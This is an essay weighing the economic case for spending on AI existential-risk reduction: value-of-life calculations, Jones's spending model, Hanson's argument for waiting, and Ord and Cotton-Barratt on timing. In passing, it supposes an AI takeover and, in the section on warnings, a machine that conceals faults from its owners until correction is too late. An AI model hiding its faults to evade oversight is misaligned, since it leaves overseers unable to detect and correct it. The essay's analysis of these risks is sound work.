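Airline safety works the same way. *Most small probabilities aren't pascalian* gives the rate of jet engine failure as roughly one per 400,000 flight hours, and fatal crashes from this cause are much rarer. Pilots still rehearse for engine failure throughout their careers, and passengers are glad they do. The essay suggests that a chance of one in a million is large enough to treat normally. Wiblin's 1 in 17,000 is well above that, if one accepts his inputs.

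### The price of a small risk

Governments have to decide how much to spend on small reductions in the risk of death, for instance when they set standards for cars or drinking water. The US government uses a figure called the value of a statistical life. Suppose 10,000 people would each pay $1,000 to escape a 1 in 10,000 risk of dying this year. Together they would pay $10 million to prevent, on average, one death, so the value of a statistical life is $10 million. This figure measures how people trade money against small risks, not the price of a particular person's life.

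Economists estimate the figure by asking people, or by looking at what buyers pay for airbags and bicycle helmets and at the extra wages that dangerous jobs pay. The US Department of Transportation's main figure for 2021 was $11.8 million, with a range of about $7 million to $16.5 million.

There are about 335 million Americans, so a programme that lowers the risk of human extinction by one in a million saves 335 American lives in expectation. If each life is valued at a round $10 million, that benefit is worth $3.35 billion. This sum leaves out foreigners and everyone not yet born. By the same arithmetic, a $1 billion programme would pay for itself if it lowered the risk of extinction by about three in ten million. Nobody could detect such a small change, so critics and supporters alike would find it hard to show whether the programme had worked.

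### A budget for catastrophes

Shulman and Thornley do this kind of analysis for the US government in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?* They define a global catastrophe as an event that kills at least five billion people, and take most of their risk figures from Toby Ord. Ord puts the chance of existential catastrophe over the next hundred years at 10 per cent from AI and 3 per cent from engineered pandemics, and the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent. If the three risks are independent, the chance of at least one occurring is about 17 per cent in a century, or 1.85 per cent in a decade. Five billion is at least five-ninths of the people likely to be alive, so an American's risk of dying in such a catastrophe in the next ten years is about 1 per cent, roughly ten times the risk of dying in a car accident.

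Their proposed programme would cost less than $400 billion over the decade. Most of the money would go on pandemics, for prototype vaccines, better protective equipment and a network to look for new pathogens in waste water. AI safety research and governance would get up to $10 billion, and measures against nuclear war about the same. Shulman and Thornley assume that all this together would cut the risk of a global catastrophe in the decade by at least 0.1 percentage points. The benefit to Americans is then:

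- Cut in each American's risk of death: 0.1 × 5/9 ≈ 0.055 percentage points.
- Lives saved in expectation: 0.055 per cent of 330 million = 181,500.
- Value at $7 million a life: $1.27 trillion.
- Value after discounting at 7 per cent a year for ten years: $646 billion.

So the programme's benefits exceed its cost even with the lowest official value of life and the highest official discount rate. Americans who are already alive would gain about 80 per cent of the years of life it saves, and the benefit to them alone, $517 billion, covers the cost. Under the assumptions Shulman and Thornley think more realistic (a 0.5-percentage-point cut in risk, $11.8 million a life and a 3 per cent discount rate), the benefits are more than twenty times the cost.

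The weakest part of the argument is the assumed cut in risk of 0.1 percentage points. To make it plausible, they ask us to imagine all the ways the world might be, given what we know, and claim that the programme would prevent a catastrophe this decade in at least one in a thousand of them. They call this a low bar, and it may well be, but the claim that the programme clears it is still a judgement.

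They also count Ord's 10 per cent as a chance that five billion people die, although it is a chance of existential catastrophe, which could include a takeover that leaves most people alive. But AI's share of the cost is so small that this hardly matters. On the cautious figures above, $10 billion is well spent if it lowers the decade's risk by about 1 in 65,000. Ord's estimate implies an AI risk of about 1 in 100 for the decade, so the money would have to remove about 1/700 of that risk.

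This is a good argument for giving AI attention, but not for giving it priority over other risks. The nuclear measures cost about as much and would pass the same test. Shulman and Thornley think the pandemic measures would be worth the money even if they only made outbreaks like Covid less frequent. Nuclear war also becomes a higher priority if deaths in the present generation are what count. Ord puts the chance of a full-scale nuclear war at 5 per cent, a risk that a government protecting its citizens has to care about. Longtermists mainly care about the chance of a nuclear war from which humanity never recovers, which he puts at only 0.1 per cent. Shulman and Thornley accept that a longtermist government with a fixed budget would probably move money from nuclear safety to AI and pandemics.

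### Why a democracy cannot use the longtermist argument

Shulman and Thornley have sympathy for longtermism, but they think it is the wrong argument to put to a government. Many voters do not believe that it would be an overwhelming loss if future generations never existed. The argument would also justify excessive sacrifices by people alive today. For example, the state could pay scientists large salaries to stay out of risky fields, or build sealed underground colonies whose residents never leave and train to restart civilisation, all funded by higher taxes and cuts to pensions, medical care and parks.

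Voters would throw out a government that tried this, and Shulman and Thornley think there are clear moral objections to imposing such a policy on them anyway. Their claim is about what a democracy could adopt and keep up, and it doesn't settle whether the longtermist argument is sound.

They add that longtermists would lose little by settling for ordinary cost-benefit analysis, because the best measures pass it and each one makes the next less useful. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that an engineered pathogen infects more than a thousand people, and a 10 per cent chance that such an outbreak leads to existential catastrophe. The total risk of catastrophe is 1 per cent. A measure that halves either chance removes 0.5 percentage points if it comes first, but only 0.25 if it comes second. This seems right, but they don't estimate how fast returns fall for AI, so it is uncertain how much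 a longtermist would give up.

### From Covid to a share of national income

The Stanford economist Charles Jones (2025) gives a much larger figure in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*. He starts from Covid-19, which had a mortality rate of around 0.3 per cent. Americans stayed at home and closed businesses, losing nearly 4 per cent of a year's gross domestic product (GDP). Many experts think the risk from AI over the next decade or two is at least as large, so a similar sacrifice might be reasonable. Jones does not rely on the comparison, since nobody knows whether the response to Covid was the right size.

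He then values a life at $10 million, which implies that an American should be willing to pay $100,000 to avoid a 1 per cent risk of death. This is more than a year's GDP per person, about $85,000. But the payment protects the whole of a person's remaining life, so it makes sense to spread it over time. If the danger comes within ten or twenty years, the payment amounts to between 5 and 10 per cent of income a year.

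That would be the right sum if it bought complete safety, so Jones builds a model to allow for the fact that it might not. A typical person decides how much to consume and how much to spend on reducing a single risk of extinction, which comes due at the end of a period of T years. If society spends X years' worth of GDP in total, the risk that remains is

(1 − φ)δ₀ + φδ₀(1 − ξ)^X

Here δ₀ is the risk if nobody spends anything, φ is the share of that risk that spending can remove, and ξ is the fraction of that share that spending one year's GDP would remove. In the baseline, δ₀ is 1 per cent, φ and ξ are both one half, T is ten years, and future generations are given no weight. Spending one year of American GDP would therefore cut the risk from 1 per cent to 0.75 per cent.

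The baseline answer is that Americans should spend 15.8 per cent of GDP a year for ten years, which would bring the risk down to 0.67 per cent. Jones then changed one assumption at a time:

| Change from the baseline | Best spending, per cent of GDP a year |
|---|---|
| No change | 15.8 |
| Initial risk is 0.5 per cent | 8.3 |
| Initial risk is 2 per cent | 23.2 |
| Money can remove only 20 per cent of the risk | 5.9 |
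| A year's GDP removes 20 per cent of the removable risk | 7.2 |
| A life is worth $5 million | 8.3 |
| The danger is 20 years away | 10.2 |
| One future generation counts as well | 29.5 |

Because nobody knows the true values, Jones also ran 10 million simulations with random inputs. The initial risk ranged from 0 to 2 per cent, the share of it that spending could remove from none to all, and the value of a life from $5 million to $15 million. The best level of spending averaged 8.1 per cent of GDP a year. It was at least 1 per cent of GDP, or more than $310 billion a year, in 65 per cent of the runs, and zero in 33 per cent. Jones told Gilson (2026), writing for Stanford's business school, that he could not say what the right number was, but that it was "way bigger than anything we're spending now".

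### The assumption that drives the result

In Jones's model, it is best to spend nothing if ξ × T × W is less than 1, where W is the value of the removable risk in years of GDP. W is 0.6 in the baseline, because a life is worth about 120 years of average consumption and half of a 1 per cent risk can be removed. The product is then 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the best budget is large. If money is five times less effective, or can remove only a fifth as much of the risk, the product falls to 0.6 and the best budget is zero. The best budget is also zero if the initial risk is 0.1 per cent.

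Economists have worked for decades on estimating the value of life, but not on estimating how effective this spending would be. Jones has no data for ξ or φ, and he does not say what the money would buy. He tries a wide range of values instead, which is honest, but the resulting average of 8.1 per cent mostly reflects the range he chose.

There also seems to be a mistake in the model. In the baseline, spending a year's GDP costs each American $85,000 and lowers the risk by a quarter of a percentage point. At $10 million a life, that reduction is worth $25,000. The spending therefore isn't worthwhile by the standard Jones starts from, yet the model's recommended spending is more than a year and a half of GDP. The cause appears to be a mismatch of units. Jones calculates the fall in risk from ten years of spending but counts the lost consumption as if it lasted one year.

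If both sides cover the same ten years, T drops out of the test and the product is 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.3. Recommended spending is then zero in the baseline, and would be zero in most of the simulated runs. At a higher risk of 5 per cent, which is within the range reported in surveys of AI researchers, recommended spending in the corrected baseline is about 8 per cent of GDP a year.

None of this undermines the simpler case for a smaller budget. In slides from August 2025, Jones called it "straightforward to justify" spending $100 billion a year. Over ten years that is $1 trillion, which, at $10 million a life, pays for itself if it lowers the risk of extinction by 0.03 percentage points. If the risk is 1 per cent, the spending needs to remove only about a thirtieth of it. Jones's own baseline is more pessimistic and implies a cut of about 0.012 points, because his formula spreads the benefit over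 several years of GDP. The first few billion dollars could easily do better than his curve suggests, since they would fund the most promising work, but they could also achieve nothing if nobody yet knows what to do.

Growiec and Prettner (2025) avoid this difficulty by assuming that spending on safety makes a good outcome certain. In *The Economics of p(doom)*, they compare that future with a risky one and find that a benevolent planner would give up at least 10 per cent of consumption every year to avoid the danger, even on the low risk estimates of the AI researcher Yann LeCun. Their figure is therefore an estimate of what guaranteed safety would be worth if money could buy it.

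### What people pay to stop asteroids

The economist Judith Chevalier commented on Jones's paper in *Existential AI risk* (Chevalier, 2025). She wrote that his main conclusion, that society should invest significantly against the threat, seems incontrovertible. But she doubted that the official value of life predicts what governments will pay to prevent extinction, and she used asteroids as a test case.

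By her rough estimate, the United States has paid about $3 billion for a programme that halved the risk of a devastating impact. Over ten years, this lowers an American's risk of death by about 1.2 in 100,000, which saves an expected 4,000 or so lives among 340 million people. That is about $0.75 million per life, a tenth of the $7.5 million that Jones would use for a danger ten years off. Other countries, apart from the Europeans, spend almost nothing. If a life is valued at $0.75 million, even Jones's uncorrected baseline would recommend spending nothing on AI.

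Chevalier offers several explanations. People may not think extinction is as bad as the sum of the individual deaths, which is how Jones counts it. Or they may care a great deal but be unable to judge whether a budget for a very unlikely event is big enough. The second seems more likely, since only 9 per cent of Americans in a 2023 survey she cites thought NASA should not work on asteroid defence. In any case, a government's spending shows how much it is willing to do, which may be too little.

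Her point about other countries is harder to answer. A vaccine programme can serve a nation's own citizens first, but if one country prevents human extinction, everyone benefits, including those who paid nothing. Worse, if the United States slows its own AI development, poorer countries may see a reason to speed up theirs. Shulman and Thornley see the shared benefit as an opportunity. A measure that cost $1 trillion and cut risk by 0.1 percentage points would be too expensive for the United States alone on their cautious figures, but a coalition of countries could share the cost and each gain more than it spent.

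### The cost of slowing down

The economist Joshua Gans heard Jones present his paper and wrote about it on his blog. Gans thinks the only known way to deal with the risk from superintelligent AI is to slow its development dramatically, and that this will not happen because AI is too valuable. He also sees that value as a reason to doubt the danger. In his account, the usual fear is that AI would kill us because we threaten its existence. But if we find AI too useful to slow down, he argues, we do not threaten it, so it has no need to kill us.

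That answers only one version of the fear. In GiveWell's scenario, the machine takes resources that people need, and could do so whether or not anyone threatened it. Gans has a stronger argument about the harm from delay, and anyone who counts only present lives has to take it seriously, because AI might also save some of those lives.

In an earlier paper, summarised in his slides, Jones imagined that AI would raise economic growth to 10 per cent a year but carry a one-time risk of killing everyone. How much risk people should accept depends on how quickly extra consumption loses its value to them. If it loses value slowly, they should accept a 33 per cent chance of death. If it loses value faster, which he thinks is more realistic for people who already own plenty, the limit falls to 2 per cent or less. But if AI also halved death rates by curing cancer and heart disease, even these more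 cautious people should accept about 25 per cent, since death from AI is no worse than death from cancer for someone who cares only about staying alive.

Bostrom has come to a similar view of what present people should want. In *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence* (Bostrom, 2026), he compares building superintelligence to risky surgery for an otherwise fatal condition. He finds that if only existing people count, even a high probability of catastrophe is often worth accepting. In 2003, by contrast, he counted future generations and advised putting safety before speed. So the case from present lives is strongest for research that makes AI safer without delaying it, and much weaker for a long pause.

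### A good buy, but perhaps not the best

A government that spends up to $10 million to save a life will fund many projects, so a project's passing that test is weak evidence that it deserves priority. Charities can often save lives for far less. Greaves and MacAskill supposed that $1 billion would cut the risk of catastrophe by one in 100,000. If we count only the eight billion people now alive, and assume that the catastrophe would kill them all, this would save an expected 80,000 lives at $12,500 each. That is very cheap by the US government's standards, but bed nets save a life for about $4,000, roughly a third as much.

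Lewis (2018), in *The person-affecting value of existential risk reduction*, made a similar estimate for existential risks in general. The world had 7.6 billion people, with a mean age of 38 and a life expectancy of 70.5. If everyone died tomorrow, each would lose 32.5 years on average, for a total of 247 billion years of life. Assuming a 1 per cent risk of extinction over the century, he estimated that reducing the risk would cost about $13,000 per year of life saved. That compares favourably with health care in rich countries, though not with the best work in poor ones.

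Estimates like these could easily be wrong by a factor of ten in either direction. One participant in the discussion of *Prioritizing x-risks may require caring about future people* reported analyses in which AI safety saved present lives more cheaply than the charities GiveWell recommends. But when future generations are left out, AI safety no longer leads by many orders of magnitude, and the ranking depends on guesses about how effective the work is.

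### When nobody now alive is in danger

This case depends on how soon the danger comes. Jones's average American is about 40 and has 40 years left. A danger ten years away threatens only the last 30 of those years, so he reduces the value of life by a quarter. If the danger is 40 years away, the same adjustment reduces that value to zero. Younger people and children would still be at risk then, but even they would be dead before a takeover in 2226.

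Shulman and Thornley's figures shrink sharply in the same way, because official practice counts the lives of later citizens but discounts them. A benefit of $1.27 trillion that arrives in 200 years is worth about $3.4 billion today at 3 per cent a year. At the 7 per cent they used for their cautious estimate, it is worth about $1.7 million.

Someone who thinks dangerous AI is probably centuries away can still appeal to the lives of people now living, but someone who is certain of it cannot. Suppose AI has a 1 per cent chance of ever causing extinction and, if it does, a one in ten chance of doing so within twenty years. The risk in that period is 0.1 per cent. Removing a tenth of that risk would be worth about $335 billion to Americans at $10 million a life, before any discounting. All of that value comes from the possibility that extinction would happen within those twenty years.

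Otherwise, far-off AI can count in this case only if living people care about it. Shulman and Thornley argue that a government should count its citizens' willingness to pay for moral causes that don't benefit them, as US agencies have sometimes done. They have in mind refuges where a few survivors could rebuild civilisation after a disaster. If each American would give $5 a year, the total would be $1.65 billion a year, and the method would also let citizens choose to spend it on preventing an AI takeover in the twenty-third century. The amount depends on what citizens are willing to give, and Shulman and Thornley think longtermists should try to persuade them to give more.

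## The case for waiting until advanced AI is closer

People who want to fund protection against an AI takeover in the twenty-third century still have to decide when to spend the money. Greaves and MacAskill suggested saving it as a fallback, in case nobody can do anything useful yet. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, mainly recommends saving. He agrees that AI will be a large part of the world when it arrives, and that it will deserve a fair amount of effort at some point, but he thinks most of the work should wait until there are real systems to study. He disputes the fourth premise, about what people can usefully do now, rather than the size of the stakes.

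### Why later work might be better

In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson*, a September 2019 interview, Hanson argued for waiting because people will know more about the problem later and, if they save their resources, will have more to spend on it. Both points apply to almost any distant problem, so he wants a special reason from anyone who proposes to start early. He asked his interviewers to imagine people in the year 1000 trying to deal with nuclear war or social media addiction. They could not have made a useful start. Founding a field of study to have experts ready would not have helped either, because a field takes some years to build but not a thousand.

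In *Why Not Wait On AI Risk?* (June 2022), Hanson added that people have usually learned to control a system by knowing in detail how it does its job. If a taxi firm's scheduling AI stops sending cars to waiting passengers, the firm soon notices and replaces it. An AI that ran the whole firm, or an army, could do more damage before anyone cut off its supplies. But human managers and generals also stage coups, and Hanson sees no reason to fear an AI's coup more than theirs. Owners who lose control of a firm mostly hurt themselves, so they have good reason to be careful. Where bystanders are in danger, as with cars and planes, the law can hold owners liable and insurance can cover the losses.

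He also points out that firms and governments are already far more capable than any individual, yet competition keeps them tolerable. Workers can change employers, and armies restrain one another. If many AI systems of similar ability compete, he expects these checks to keep working, with AI advisers helping the humans. But all his examples are of failures that the rest of the world survives, and liability offers no protection against an accident that kills everyone.

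For Hanson, the case for early work depends largely on the chance of a local intelligence explosion, or foom, in which one small AI project quickly becomes more powerful than the rest of the world. Competitors could not restrain such a system, and there would be no smaller accidents to learn from first. He accepts that early work would make sense if foom were likely, because people would have to act before it began without knowing when that would be. In 2017 he wrote that, as far as he could tell, foom was still the main reason for society at large to worry about AI then. Without foom, he would leave each project to its own developers.

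The probability of foom depends on what he calls the lumpiness of progress, or how much of it comes in a few big jumps. Suppose the best guess is that advanced AI is 200 years away. If it will arrive in a single jump that could happen at any time, the chance is 1 in 200 each year and about 9.5 per cent within twenty years. If it will come through thousands of small steps, the date might vary by only 10 per cent either way, so it would not arrive in the next twenty years. The average wait is 200 years in both cases, but there is a reason to hurry only if AI will arrive in a single jump.

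Hanson thinks history suggests that AI will improve in small steps. In any academic field, the most cited papers account for a fairly small share of citations. The performance of the best locomotives rose fairly smoothly from about 1800. He considers AlphaGo, the program that beat champion players at the board game Go, a jump no larger than others in seventy years of computing. This evidence is rather indirect, because citations measure how much other researchers use a paper, not how much it adds to what machines can do. Even a system that improves smoothly can pass a point at which it becomes dangerous.

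In 2019 he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several. Even so, he wanted a few people to track the problem and warn everyone else if they saw signs of it coming. But he thought too large a share of the people who think seriously about the future were focused on AI. He also worried that if too many of them raised the alarm too soon, the public would learn to ignore the warnings before the danger arrived.

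Andrew Ng, then at the Chinese internet company Baidu, defended waiting by comparing worry about evil AI to worry about overpopulation on Mars. The fullest version is in Jezebel's *The case against killer robots*. Ng imagined people dying of pollution on an overcrowded Mars, hundreds of years from now, and someone asking how he could not care about them. He answered that it is not productive to work on that today, and he felt the same about AI that might turn evil in the distant future: "I don't know how to productively work on that". He later added, answering a reader's question in *Is AI an existential threat to humanity?*, that we have not even landed on the planet. Fortune (2016) reported that he did not object to other people forming committees on the subject but did not want to sit on one.

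So Ng, too, was questioning what anyone could do, though he did not rule out others trying. But a colony on Mars would fill up over decades, and the settlers could track their numbers as it grew. His comparison with overpopulation on Mars supports waiting only if dangerous AI would develop as slowly and be as easy to see coming.

### What a million dollars becomes

At a real return of 5 per cent a year, $1 million grows to about $131 million in a century and about $17 billion in 200 years. If a dollar did as much good in the future as it does today, a donor who cared equally about all generations would have to be very sure of today's opportunities to spend the money now instead of investing it.

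Small changes in the assumptions greatly reduce the sum. At a return of 4 per cent, the fund reaches only $50 million in a century. If the fund has a 2 per cent chance each year of being lost entirely, to war, confiscation or trustees who prefer another cause, its expected value falls from $131 million to $17 million. Safety research also spends its money mostly on people's time, so if researchers' pay rises by 2 per cent a year, $131 million in a hundred years will buy only about eighteen times as much work as $1 million buys now.

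Eighteen times as much work, by people who know far more, is still a very good bargain. But saving is the better choice only under these conditions:

1. The danger does not arrive before the money is spent, or it comes with enough warning to spend the money in time.
2. A large sum spent late can do the job, so the work does not need decades of steps taken one after another.
3. No early work would multiply faster than the fund.

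### Work that grows faster than money

Ord focused mainly on the third condition in *The timing of labour aimed at reducing existential risk* (2014). He agreed with much of the case for waiting. Someone who spends a decade on making self-improving AI safe may later find that another risk mattered more, that regulation would have worked better, or that ordinary AI researchers would have solved the problem anyway. Ord called this nearsightedness, and thought it might well give specific research done in 2014 less than a tenth of the expected value of the same research done later.

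But Ord separated research on the danger itself from work that makes later research better or more plentiful. Correcting a movement's direction is more useful early, before it has gone far the wrong way. Training is useful for a whole career. Recruits bring in further recruits, and Ord thought that an hour spent early on building a movement could well produce a hundred hours of work later. By comparison, money invested at 5 per cent takes 94 years to grow a hundredfold. By his estimates, a donor should hold off on funding most technical research but should not simply leave the money in the bank.

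Recruitment has limits, as Ord said. It slows once the people who are easiest to persuade have joined, and a movement that grows too quickly may collapse or drift from its purpose. He was also considering a wait of 25 to 35 years. A movement founded two centuries too early would have to pass its purpose down through about seven generations, and Hanson's example of the year 1000 seems right for a wait that long.

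Ord allowed for some early technical research as well. It can show whether a risk is credible, win the respect of academics, and give recruits something concrete to work on. Some problems may also have to be solved in stages, as a builder must finish one storey of a skyscraper before starting the next. He was least certain about this last reason, because the examples he knew from business had lead times of a couple of years at most.

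### Preparing for an early arrival

Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, added a reason to do technical work early even if advanced AI is probably far off. If it comes soon, only the people working now can help, whereas a later arrival would give many more people time to work on its safety.

He compared AI that arrives within twenty years (S, for soon) with AI that arrives in the fifty years after that (L, for later). When nobody knows how hard a problem is, he argued, the chance of solving it rises roughly with the logarithm of the total effort. One more unit of work is then worth about 1/r, where r is all the effort that people make before the deadline. The value of extra work aimed at an early arrival, relative to work aimed at a late one, is

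(p_S ÷ p_L) × (n_S ÷ n_L) × (r_L ÷ r_S)

Here p is the probability of each case and n is how relevant today's work would be to it. Cotton-Barratt collected estimates from researchers at the Future of Humanity Institute, the Oxford centre where he worked. The median estimates were 0.22, 1.5 and 10, which multiply to 3.3. These researchers typically thought a late arrival was four or five times as likely as an early one, but their estimates imply that work aimed at an early arrival does about three times as much good.

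Their individual estimates varied so much that multiplying the lowest figures for each factor gives 0.12, while multiplying the highest gives 153. Cotton-Barratt also tried a model in which work done now attracts more work in future. The medians then gave 0.66, which favours preparing for a late arrival. He concluded that neither kind of work beats the other by several orders of magnitude, and that people may be neglecting the early case. He suspected that this was partly from fear of embarrassment, since anyone who spends twenty years preparing for a 1 per cent chance that AI comes soon will very probably look foolish.

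Ord has come to a similar position. In an August 2026 interview with Wiblin, he agreed that work aimed at an early arrival is more concrete and more neglected, though he still wanted a balance.

Cotton-Barratt defends acting now on the small chance that AI is close. He leaves out scenarios in which AI arrives more than seventy years from now, because current work probably matters less in them. His argument therefore gives someone who is sure that AI is centuries away little reason to act now.

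His assumption about diminishing returns also makes it possible to compare saving with spending. Suppose there is a 10 per cent chance that AI arrives in 20 years, after the world has spent $1 billion on its safety, and a 90 per cent chance that it arrives in 100 years, after the world has spent $1 trillion. A donor has $1 million. Each option scores the probability of the case in which the money is used, times the donor's share of all spending in that case:

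- **Spend now, on preparing for an early arrival:** 0.1 × $1 million ÷ $1 billion = 1.0 in 10,000.
- **Save for a century, with no warning if AI comes early:** 0.9 × $131 million ÷ $1 trillion = 1.2 in 10,000.
- **Save, with enough warning to spend the fund in year 20:** the same 1.2, plus 0.1 × $2.65 million ÷ $1 billion, which makes about 3.8 in 10,000.

These amounts are invented, and only the ratios between the scores matter. With warning, saving is nearly four times as good as spending now. Without warning, the two are almost equally good, but if the return is 4 per cent instead of 5, spending now is about twice as good as saving. So for a donor undecided between Hanson and his critics, the most important question is whether there would be a warning.

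### Whether there would be a warning

In 2019 Wei Dai, who writes on AI safety, answered Hanson with *Some disjunctive reasons for urgency on AI risk*, which lists reasons to start early that do not depend on foom. Machines much more capable than people might not respect people's property, even if no single machine took over. Safe designs might cost so much more to build and run that they could never catch up with unsafe ones already in use. AI systems might come to control most of the economy in what seemed to humans a short time. They might also become so persuasive that people who kept their property lost control of their beliefs.

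Hanson replied that if such problems gave warning, waiting would still make sense. He wrote that solving a problem depends mostly on the total resources devoted to it, not on time. Several readers disagreed. One compared AI safety with the invention of general relativity, arguing that fifty mediocre physicists could not have replaced Einstein and that fifty Einsteins would not have finished fifty times sooner. Dai added that the field did not lack money. By the time warning signs were clear, there would be plenty of it, and a saved fund would compete with the rest for the same few qualified researchers.

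If they are right, Hanson's advice fails the second condition for saving. Dai thought the safest methods might depend on solving hard philosophical problems, which could take a century. That would justify starting even if AI were a century away. Hanson doubted philosophy would help much, and expected useful work to begin once people could see what the systems were like. Neither had much evidence, because nobody had yet made a powerful AI safe by any method.

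Other critics compared the arrival of AI with that of aliens. The physicist Stephen Hawking, the computer scientist Stuart Russell and two colleagues did this in a 2014 article for The Independent, *Transcendence looks at the implications of artificial intelligence*. They argued that if a superior alien civilisation wrote to say it would arrive in a few decades, we would probably not just tell it to call when it got here. Yet they thought people were treating AI more or less that way. In Russell's 2019 book *Human Compatible*, the aliens send an email giving 30 to 50 years' notice. They get an automatic reply saying that humanity is out of the office, as Henshall recounts in a profile of Russell for *Time*.

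Russell also asked whether anyone would call it too soon to worry about a large asteroid due to hit the Earth in 2069. His point was that when to start depends on how long a solution takes as well as on when the problem arrives. He expected superintelligent AI in about eighty years, but he wanted developers to abandon their standard method of giving machines fixed objectives, and he thought that would take a long time.

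In his review of the book, *Russell’s Human Compatible*, Hanson rejected the comparison with the asteroid. Astronomers could tell us an asteroid's size, its path and the year it would hit. AI, he wrote, is more like being told that a "thing" will "interact" with us in some way at some time, and that we will know much more about it a decade beforehand. He thought it was usually best in such cases to gather general resources and wait.

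The alien message analogy has the same weakness as the asteroid one, because the message comes with a date and a known sender. It shows that people should start preparing for a certain event a few decades ahead, but it gives little reason to prepare now for a danger that may be centuries off or may never come. AI also differs from aliens in that people will design it. This strengthens the case for early work, which can achieve more as a result, but it also strengthens the case for waiting, because the designers will learn as they build.

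Hanson counts on that learning. In 2023 he predicted that the shift to an economy dominated by AI would last roughly a decade, and that ordinary testing would have plenty of time to catch problems. When *Contra Hanson on AI Risk* disputed this, he replied that businesses track their revenue closely and would investigate if customers started to leave. A critic answered that a machine planning to take over would have no reason to lose its owners money beforehand. If a fault can stay hidden until it is too late to correct, people will get no warning of it even if progress is slow. That possibility is serious enough to give society a good reason to start early even without foom.

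Ord argued in a March 2026 piece for Forethought that people are unlikely to settle when transformative AI will come until it is almost here, and that only blunt, hasty responses will then be possible. He also warned ministers against using the uncertainty as an excuse to believe whichever credible date they prefer. That would be like a mayor hearing that the local volcano has a 20 per cent chance of erupting next year and carrying on as if it won't.

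### How the advice has fared

AI has advanced much faster than Hanson and Ng expected. In the 2019 discussion with Dai, Hanson wrote that artificial general intelligence "isn't remotely close". By February 2026 an article in *Nature* had argued that the best existing systems already qualified. Ord, who reported this for Forethought, would set a higher standard but thought the question was already debatable. Those who urged early work had no good forecast either. Dai admitted in 2019 that he knew of no really good argument that such AI would come within a few decades.

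On other points Hanson has done better. No local intelligence explosion has happened, and several companies sell systems of broadly similar ability, much as he predicted. In 2019 he offered to bet against a 15 per cent chance that human labour would be obsolete within ten years, and he may yet win. Some researchers still share his general outlook. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that AI is better understood as a technology like electricity than as a separate and potentially superintelligent species. Ng has not changed his mind much. He called fears of catastrophe "vastly overhyped" in *Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum*.

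A donor who took Hanson's advice in 2019 and earned 5 per cent a year would have had about $1.4 million by 2026 for every million saved, far less than $131 million. The donor would also have had real systems to study, and Hanson always said the time to begin was when such systems existed. So his reasoning now supports waiting much less than it did in 2019.

The record of early technical work is mixed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Yudkowsky co-founded, spent much of the 2010s on the mathematics of idealised agents. Companies seem to have used little of that theory in training large language models, and in 2024 the institute made policy and public communication its priority. Part of the reason the theory was little used is that, as Ord remarks, there were no large language models nine years before he wrote. Theorists in 2014 could not have studied the machines that people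 now need to control, as both he and Hanson would have predicted.

Training from human feedback is the best example against waiting. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind, some of them worried about the long-term risks of AI, taught a simulated robot to do a backflip by asking people which of two short clips looked more like one. OpenAI later used the same approach to make ChatGPT follow instructions. This early work proved useful, but it consisted of experiments on small, real systems, so it also fits Hanson's view of how people learn to control things. Because it made language models much easier to sell, people disagree about whether it lowered the risk.

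Early field-building has a clearer record. Ord recalls that when he met the political scientist Allan Dafoe, about ten years before writing his 2026 essay, he did not know what Dafoe meant by "AI governance". The field now has hundreds of practitioners, and governments want their advice. Ord also nearly didn't write *The Precipice*, his 2020 book on existential risk, because he feared that AI would arrive before the book could have any effect. He has since met many people who work on these risks because they read it. These examples are his own and his friends' successes, and failed projects are easier to forget. Still, in 2019 Hanson thought AI was too far away for field-building to be useful, and within a few years governments were looking for experts.

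Early warnings did not make the public ignore later ones, at least at first. Russell told Henshall in 2023 that governments had become receptive after he and more than 30,000 others signed an open letter calling for a pause on giant AI experiments. Hanson's worry may still prove justified. Ord expects some people to dismiss the whole subject if 2027 passes quietly, because many of them have mistaken a scenario named after that year for a firm prediction.

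## The case for putting known dangers and present harms first

Hanson would save money now to spend on AI later, while other sceptics would spend it now on something else. Some point to dangers that people understand better, such as nuclear weapons and climate change, and others point to the people AI systems already harm. These sceptics can accept that an AI takeover is possible and still think it has a weaker claim on the money.

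### What AI researchers told Alexander Kruel

Between 2011 and 2013 Alexander Kruel, who wrote on the discussion site LessWrong as XiXiDu, emailed AI researchers a list of questions about the risks of their work. He asked some of them whether the risks from AI outweighed other existential risks, such as those from advanced nanotechnology. The replies are short and informal, but they show how some specialists ranked the danger about a decade before ChatGPT made it a public controversy.

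Nils Nilsson, a Stanford professor and a founder of the field, put the chance that AI would cause human extinction this century at 0.01 per cent. "Beyond that, who knows?" he added. He thought terrorists with nuclear weapons were a greater risk, and he expected global warming and other environmental problems to do more harm than AI. Hector Levesque, who works on how machines represent knowledge, thought extinction from other causes, such as climate problems and microbiology, was much more probable. If people survived all of those, he wrote, surviving AI would be comparatively easy. The computer scientist William Uther considered global warming far more important than AI running amok, and he was also more worried about biology.

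Peter Bentley of University College London answered no. He thought a pot plant was more likely than AI to take over the world. If AI ever did kill everyone, he expected the cause to be a stupid machine that people had relied on too much. Paul Cohen of the University of Arizona, whom Kruel had not asked for a comparison, rated the chance of extinction from AI as near zero. He thought people were much more likely to ruin their universities and fight over the remaining water and land.

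These replies are weak evidence of what the profession believed. Kruel said he was writing to many hundreds of researchers, but LessWrong's *Interview series on risks from AI* lists only 36 people, including a few from other fields. Fewer still answered the question about other risks, because Kruel later dropped it. *XiXiDu's AI Risk Interview Series* (Gyrodiot, 2020) reproduces the final list of questions, which omits it. People chose whether to reply, and it is hard to guess how that biases the results, because some who thought the subject silly declined to answer while others seem to have enjoyed saying so. Not everyone was dismissive. Shane Legg, a co-founder of the AI company DeepMind, ranked AI as the greatest existential risk.

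Readers also disputed the wording. Kruel asked whether it was important to make AI "provably friendly", and the AI researcher Pat Hayes answered that a machine would have no emotional stance towards people. This did not answer Kruel's question, because a machine without feelings could still take resources that people need, as in GiveWell's scenario. An editor of LessWrong's wiki called the series "poorly thought-out". Kruel, posting as XiXiDu, replied that his questions were neutral and that he had revised them twice after asking readers for help.

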